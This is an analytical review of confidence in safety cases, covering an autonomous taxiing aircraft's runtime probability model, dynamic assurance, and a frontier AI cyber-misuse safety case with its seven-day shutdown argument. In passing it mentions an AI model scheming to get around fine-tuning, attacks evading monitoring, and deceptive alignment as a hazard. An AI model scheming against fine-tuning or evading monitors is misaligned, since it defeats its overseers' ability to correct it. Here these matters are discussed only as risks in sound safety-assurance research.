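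An autonomous taxiing system had by then become a test case for another approach, which measures confidence in one property of a system while it runs. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) studied an unmanned aircraft that follows a runway using a camera on its wing. A neural network estimates from each image how far the nose wheel is from the centreline and how far the aircraft's heading is off, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The claim to be supported is that the aircraft stays within two metres of the centreline, a limit the industrial partners obtained from professional pilots.

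The network's estimate may be wrong, so Asaadi and colleagues calculate the probability that the true distance is under two metres. They divide the possible positions across the runway into nine intervals, seven of which lie within the limit. A dynamic Bayesian network, which is a Bayesian network repeated at successive moments, gives a probability for each interval. It combines two kinds of information:

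- The aircraft's previous position and the neural network's previous estimates help to predict where the aircraft is now. Asaadi and colleagues learned this relationship from simulated runs.
- The current image is evidence of position too. A set of 280 decision trees, trained on images paired with true positions, converts it into probabilities. If a detector flags the image as unlike the training data, the image no longer counts as a good guide to position.

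Adding up the seven inner intervals gives the probability that the aircraft is within the limit, which was about 95% in one example. The model can also forecast about two seconds ahead, a period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. The system then uses the probabilities and a simple model of the danger of running off the side to choose between stopping, slowing down and continuing. The 30% threshold came from engineering judgement about how to avoid leaving the runway without stopping too often.

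All the data came from a commercial flight simulator, which records the aircraft's true position. Asaadi and colleagues used about 37,000 images to build the models, then tested them in lighting and weather that neither the models nor the neural networks had seen. These are the results for five of the test settings:

| Neural network's training | Test setting | Violations caught by the neural network | Violations caught by the probability model | Safe positions accepted by the neural network | Safe positions accepted by the probability model |
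|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

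The fourth row matters most for safety. In cloudy weather, a neural network trained only in clear weather missed 99% of the cases in which the aircraft was outside the limit. The probability model detected 99% of them but also raised a false alarm in a fifth of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit.

### What the probability measures

Denney and Pai had already developed a method for assessing confidence with Habli in 2011. It builds a Bayesian network mainly from the structure of the safety argument, and it is one of the twelve methods that Graydon and Holloway examined in 2016. In the taxiing paper, Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are hard to validate objectively because they rely on subjective data. This is close to Graydon and Holloway's criticism, although the paper does not cite their 2016 study.

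The new approach avoids much of that criticism because it concerns a physical quantity. Researchers can use a simulator to check whether the aircraft was within two metres, but they have no way to look up the correct degree of belief in a whole safety argument. Predictive power, the hardest of the 2016 study's three proposed tests, therefore becomes fairly easy to check.

The published results show how often the model is on the right side of the 30% threshold, but not whether its probabilities are accurate. A model that gave every safe position a 71% chance of being within the limit, and every violation a 69% chance, would score perfectly in the table, though both numbers would be badly wrong. To test the probabilities, researchers would collect all the moments when the model gave a chance of about 95% and check whether the aircraft was within the limit in about 95% of them.

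The choice of intervals can also affect the answer, much as merging hazards did in the 2016 counterexample. Asaadi and colleagues count it as an advantage that the model spreads its probability evenly over the positions when its inputs are unlike the data used to build it. But seven of the nine intervals are within the limit, so an even spread puts the probability of a violation at 2/9, or 22%. That is below the threshold, so the claim would still hold when the model's output gave no information about where the aircraft was. If the engineers had cut each of the two outer intervals in half, an even spread would put the probability of a violation at 4/11, or 36%, and the claim would fail. The overrun model or the detector for unusual images might still stop the aircraft, but Asaadi and colleagues do not discuss this case.

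Even a perfectly accurate probability would support only one subclaim of a safety case for taxiing. The paper leaves out obstacles on the runway and leaves for future work whether the software that calculates the probability is reliable. The safety case also needs an argument that the simulator resembles real runways closely enough, the same difficulty as with the drug pump's laboratory tests. A 95% figure for the aircraft's position therefore doesn't mean 95% confidence that the aircraft is safe to taxi.

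### Safety cases updated in operation

The taxiing work belongs to a wider effort to keep safety cases up to date while a system is in use. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, propose comparing the event rates assumed in a safety case with those observed in service. Suppose engineers saw a fault five times in 1,000 simulated runs and therefore assumed a rate of 0.5%. They would expect it once in the next 200 missions. If it happens three times, the new estimate is (5 + 3) / (1,000 + 200), or 0.67%. The engineers then recalculate the risk of an accident. If the risk now exceeds the safety target, they stop operating the aircraft. If it has risen but is still within the target, they can improve a safeguard or accept the extra risk.

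Colours can also show the state of the argument, with green for high confidence, orange for uncertainty, and red for very low confidence or none. Live data can change the colour of the evidence, and rules carry the change up to the claims above. A strict rule turns a parent claim red if any subclaim is red, while a more permissive rule keeps the parent from turning red as long as another subclaim is green. Denney and colleagues offer both rules but give no evidence about which leads to better decisions.

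Monitoring of this kind collects some of the data that Graydon and Holloway found missing. It works best for fairly common events. If engineers assume that a fault occurs once in a million missions, they should expect 0.0002 occurrences in 200 missions, so 200 missions without the fault are almost no evidence that they were right. And finding that the assumptions in one safety case were accurate does not show that writing it made the aircraft safer.

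### NASA's work in 2025 and 2026

At the close of a NASA project on assuring autonomy, Morris and Brat described DO-178C as part of a well-established path to certification for traditional systems, but said it was unclear whether any such path existed for autonomous or AI-enabled ones (*R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, April 2025). Their approach includes careful changes to existing industry standards for aircraft development and safety assessment. This is a sensible way to work with regulators, but how well the existing standards work is an open question, and it would remain open for new guidelines based on them.

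Some NASA researchers ask questions similar to Graydon's. In *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) proposed the concept of "assurance efficacy" because it is difficult to judge how well runtime monitoring, formal methods and testing work on autonomous aircraft. In *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, Neogi (2025) asks what evidence would be sufficient to show that a machine-learning component meets its requirements.

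The most detailed of the 2025 work is by one of the authors of the taxiing paper. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from a safety target and works down to the accuracy that a neural network needs. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign with a probability of at most 0.0002 per taxi operation. The network examines twelve images, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it misses the sign only if the network fails on seven or more. Pai requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of seven or more is

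Σ C(12, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12−i), for i from 7 to 12, ≈ 0.00005,

which is a quarter of what the target allows.

Pai accepts that the misses are not independent, because successive video frames show nearly the same scene. In the extreme case, if the network either detects the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve, a 10% miss rate per image means a 10% chance of missing the sign, which is 500 times the limit. Pai replies that the independence assumption is only for setting the requirements, and that engineers must verify the system on realistic, correlated data. Since the requirements include the overall limit of 0.0002, proper verification should catch the problem. But meeting the 10% figure does not guarantee that the system meets its safety target, even though Pai describes the requirements as meeting it "by construction".

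This method answers part of the 2016 criticism because its numbers come from a stated safety target and engineers can test them against data. It does not answer the demand for evidence that the method itself works. Pai does not cite Graydon and leaves robust validation to future work because it would need a careful research design.

Graydon's work has had a more direct influence through the FAA. Explicate '78 contributed to the first draft of the Overarching Properties, a short set of general properties meant to give developers another route to approval. In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues evaluate and improve an approach based on these properties by applying it to an AI-assisted system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. A single example can reveal gaps in a method, but determining whether the new route produces safer aircraft than DO-178C would require the kind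 of comparison Graydon and Holloway called for.

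## A frontier AI cyber safety case and the literature around it

In February 2025, frontier AI developers had no standard for how much assurance is enough, whereas aircraft software developers could at least point to DO-178C. That month, Barrett, Fox and colleagues published *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which examines whether developers could use a measure of confidence to decide when they have enough assurance. They applied Assurance 2.0 to a template by Goemans and colleagues for an inability argument, a safety case claiming that an AI system lacks the capability to cause a given harm, in this case cyber misuse.

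The top claim, that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, has two subclaims. The first is that, even without safeguards, the system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more dangerous. Developers can test this by giving the model hacking tasks and comparing its scores with a baseline. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Developers cannot write tests for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues propose watching for novel attacks after deployment.

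### The seven-day shutdown

Barrett and colleagues turn this proposal into a fuller argument, with invented details. The idea is that the developer would take the model offline within seven days, before a novel attack could do $1 billion of harm. Three subclaims support the seven-day limit:

- Monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
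- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

One, five and one add up to seven, but that alone does not establish the limit, because a report of an attack might go unread over a weekend. Barrett and colleagues make the step valid by adding a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay.

The first subclaim may still be false, because attackers try to avoid detection and novel attacks that involved no AI have gone unnoticed for many weeks. This defeater undermines the evidence about monitoring but not the argument's logic, just as testing with water left the pump argument valid. Another defeater concerns the shutdown claim, which is supported by a successful test of the emergency protocol and a side-claim that the test represents real conditions. Executives under pressure to keep the product online might ignore the protocol,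 which would make the side-claim false.

The example supports Rushby's view that a written side-claim shows reviewers where to look, but only weakly, because the same team wrote both the argument and the defeaters.

Barrett and colleagues think the first defeater will probably stand, which would end the assessment under Assurance 2.0. To continue, they assume the remaining doubt is minor and concerns only the speed of detection. The method then requires someone to assess the risk of accepting this doubt by estimating how likely a late-detected attack is and how much harm it would do. These estimates are difficult because nobody can foresee the attacks, which is why the template relies on monitoring. Barrett and colleagues expect the same difficulty with other harms from frontier AI, and suggest putting more emphasis on resilience.

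The $1 billion limit rests on a claim that no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. This leaves out damage done before detection, which could be most of the total if an attack went undetected for weeks. Past attackers also did not have this AI system, and taking it offline would not delete an exploit it had already helped someone write.

### Why seven components need 99.3% each

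To show how the numbers combine, Barrett and colleagues give each part of the argument an invented confidence level:

| Subclaim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Shutdown within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The seventh component is the side-claim about delay, which has 80% confidence. Multiplying the confidence in all seven components gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.17, or 17% confidence in the seven-day limit. Adding the doubts instead gives 150%, which would put confidence below zero, so they round it up to zero.

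They then work backwards from a target of 95%, giving all seven components the same confidence, p:

- Adding the doubts: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 99.29%.
- Multiplying the confidences: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27%.

It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure that executives will switch off a profitable product. A full safety case with 100 components would require 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% overall by multiplication, and Barrett and colleagues add that 95% may be far too low for a serious risk. The 2020 manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, had already suggested a rule for this problem, under which 15 to 25 claims of "high" confidence combine to give "medium" confidence.

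Bloomfield and Rushby have since withdrawn both formulas from general use, but this may make little difference here. If the argument needs all three time limits to hold, and they are independent, multiplying is still the right rule. Another analyst might instead use Bloomfield and Rushby's averaging rule, treating detection, revision and shutdown as equal parts of one problem. If the side-claims still multiply, confidence in the example rises from 17% to 49%, and each component needs only 98.3% to reach the target. I think averaging is a bad choice for this argument, since it would give 34% even if there were no chance that the developer would shut the model down.

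The 99.3% figure is also close to a worst case. Barrett and colleagues say that adding the doubts assumes independent claims, but the result is a valid lower limit on overall confidence however the claims depend on each other, so 99.29% for each component is always enough to reach 95% overall. If the seven claims were either all true or all false, 95% for each would be enough. Some dependence is likely, because the same budget and staff may support all three activities. The subclaims are also stricter than necessary, since a two-day detection followed by a three-day revision would still leave time for the shutdown. The calculation is a good warning about long chains of independent claims, but it does not set a general requirement for AI safety cases.

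Barrett and colleagues also consider putting the probability in the top claim, for example "the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a stated loss is at most Z%". The developer would have to support that number with evidence about the system, much as Pai works from a safety target for taxiing aircraft. This is more promising than scoring the argument from outside, although evidence about novel attacks would be just as scarce.

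### Fifty copies of a language model

Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini to estimate the probabilities the method requires. They ran a Delphi exercise, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as economist or futurist. The exercise stopped when the copies roughly agreed, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least.

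They first tried the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and since resolved. The model's probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasters', meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened, even though the humans had seen later news. Comparing estimates with real outcomes is a better check than the proponents of the twelve methods in the 2016 NASA report had offered. But a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one question from another, just by giving every question the overall rate of "yes" answers.

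The copies then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template would stand. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including 71% for cyber risks outpacing the monitoring and 67% for developers having reasons not to shut down. The eighth was 19%, for a model scheming to get around fine-tuning. Repeating the exercise ten times gave standard deviations of four to seven percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues count as evidence of reproducibility.

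The seven answers are nearly identical although the questions differ, which recalls Graydon and Holloway's warning about a method that always yields "medium". Fifty copies of one model also share its blind spots, whatever roles they are assigned. Unlike a Metaculus question, the claim that "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" has no clear resolution date.

If the eight estimates were right and the defeaters independent, the chance that none of the defeaters stands would be about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of them before relying on the template. To decide which to investigate first, they add the probability that a defeater stands to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divide by the effort required. With invented inputs, the defeater about undetected attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38, and the one about executives scores (0.65 + 0.03)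 / 0.8 = 0.85. Adding the two quantities is a mistake, because a defeater with the first one's probability and effort would score 1.25, above the one about executives, even if refuting it added no confidence. Multiplying the probability by the confidence gained would avoid this.

### The NASA review of language models

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works on language models and safety arguments. Seven proposed using models to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate arguments into formal notation. Only eight described a study of efficacy, meaning whether a method produces its intended result, judged against the alternatives. They concluded that none of the works had demonstrated efficacy.

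Four works tested a model's knowledge of notation, with questions such as how many elements a goal structure has. The answers are in online manuals, and someone can know them without being able to argue that an aircraft is safe. Six works checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. One of them had a model look for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and reported complete matches for more than half of the defeaters. But the examples in these studies came from papers older than the models' training cut-offs, so the models may have been repeating text from their training data. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what a real safety assessment needs.

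Another weakness of matching a human list is that nobody knows how many defeaters an argument should have. A model would get no credit for finding a serious problem missing from the list. Studies comparing several models or prompts usually relied on the same kind of baseline.

Graydon and Lehman are mainly concerned about the people who use the models. Supervising a model's argument is a different task from writing one, and nobody has measured how well engineers do it. Engineers might also be tempted to skip the thinking, which is the hard part of the job and how they find hazards. Graydon and Lehman want experiments that test the whole process against alternatives, including simple ones such as giving people a checklist of defeaters. Barrett and colleagues have written such a checklist for cyber inability arguments. One item on it is whether "uplift" means the same thing at the top of the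 argument as further down.

Graydon and Lehman's argument from the nature of language models is less convincing. They apply the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, speech produced without regard for the truth, to the models' output, and they expect models to struggle with unusual cases. But a reviewer can check a suggested defeater wherever it came from, and calling the output bullshit does not establish how often the suggestions are useful. The review also covers older models. Newer ones may do much better, but a quiz about notation would be just as poor a test of them.

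### Trials with real claims, and two papers from 2026

In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) reports some small trials. In one, Gemini Pro translated 285 real safety claims into simple logical statements and then back into English. A direct match came back for 101 claims, and another 148 kept their meaning, but 36 (13%) lost or changed it. One claim mentioned "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" and came back with only "complexities". The true error rate may be higher, because a wrong verb added in the first translation can survive the second and look correct.

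In another trial, ChatGPT and Gemini Pro searched the same project report for defeaters. Bloomfield used the overlap between their lists to estimate the total number of defeaters, as biologists estimate fish populations by tagging. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ defeaters and share m, the estimate is n₁n₂/m. The overall list had 40 defeaters, and the estimated total was about 70. Bloomfield calls the exercise speculative. Models with similar training data tend to find the same defeaters, which raises m and makes the estimate too low. The models also missed the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, although they found its general class.

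Bloomfield disagrees with Graydon about confidence scores but shares the worry about supervision. The slides describe using a model to search for defeaters as somewhat addictive and warn that it can replace actual thinking.

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026), which cites the NASA review, compares assurance cases written by GPT-4o with human versions. On two datasets, the model's cases recovered 99% and 75% of the human elements, but the links between elements agreed much less well, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 out of 1. Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the model captures content more reliably than structure.

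The evidence about content is weaker than it looks, because their formula pairs each human element with the model's most suitable element and sets no minimum similarity. A long enough list can therefore match everything. The model's cases were longer than the human ones in the first dataset (16 elements on average against 12) and shorter in the second (17 against 24), which could explain most of the difference between 99% and 75%. The average text similarity was only 0.04 in the first dataset and 0.11 in the second.

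*Culture Clashes* (2026) analyzes where language models could help engineers build safety-critical systems. It acknowledges that the models have improved rapidly in recent years but warns that their output may still fall short of the quality these systems require. Neither 2026 paper compares engineers who use a model with engineers who don't, the experiment Graydon and Lehman asked for.

### Who cites Graydon

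Of the works on frontier AI, the one by Barrett and colleagues makes the most use of Graydon's criticism. They cite Graydon and Holloway when choosing Assurance 2.0, and again when warning that methods for handling related defeaters need care. They leave it to future work to confirm that Assurance 2.0 escapes the criticism. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, later worked through the counterexamples, so an independent check would still be useful. Outside frontier AI, a report on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has an entry on the NASA review of language models.

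*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites Graydon twice, both times as background. It cites a 2017 paper on schools of thought in safety argumentation, and the journal version of Graydon and Holloway's study as a reference on assessing confidence and on the acceptance of qualitative arguments. Its critique does not use the counterexamples.

They criticize how AI developers and researchers have adopted safety cases. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. published the early proposals in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute set out a research agenda on safety cases that year, and its researchers have since helped write templates and sketches, including the cyber template. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic has also sketched components of a safety case for more capable models, and Apollo Research has proposed using evaluations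 to argue that a model is not scheming.

Feakins and colleagues object that these proposals mostly rely on tests of a finished model. Aircraft engineers argue from decisions made throughout design, and would not call an aircraft safe just because its test flights didn't crash. Feakins and colleagues also complain that the cyber template supports its claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument. Barrett and colleagues' seven-day example adds an argument there, though only a hypothetical one. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli and others object to the scope of this work, which they describe as focused almost exclusively on large-scale risks.

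In their own example, Feakins and colleagues start from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They address two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and argue for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This would give a reviewer more to examine than a set of test scores, but it would not strengthen the evidence for any one control.

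Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. justify safety cases by their use in other industries. Feakins et al. reply that this justification fails if AI developers drop those industries' methods. This is a good objection to borrowing only the name, but it assumes that the methods work in those industries. As evidence of wide use, Feakins et al. cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation. This shows that the notation was popular, but Graydon's question about efficacy applies to those aircraft too.

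According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This resembles Graydon's view that a valid argument cannot make up for poor evidence, though Greenblatt may have reached his view independently.
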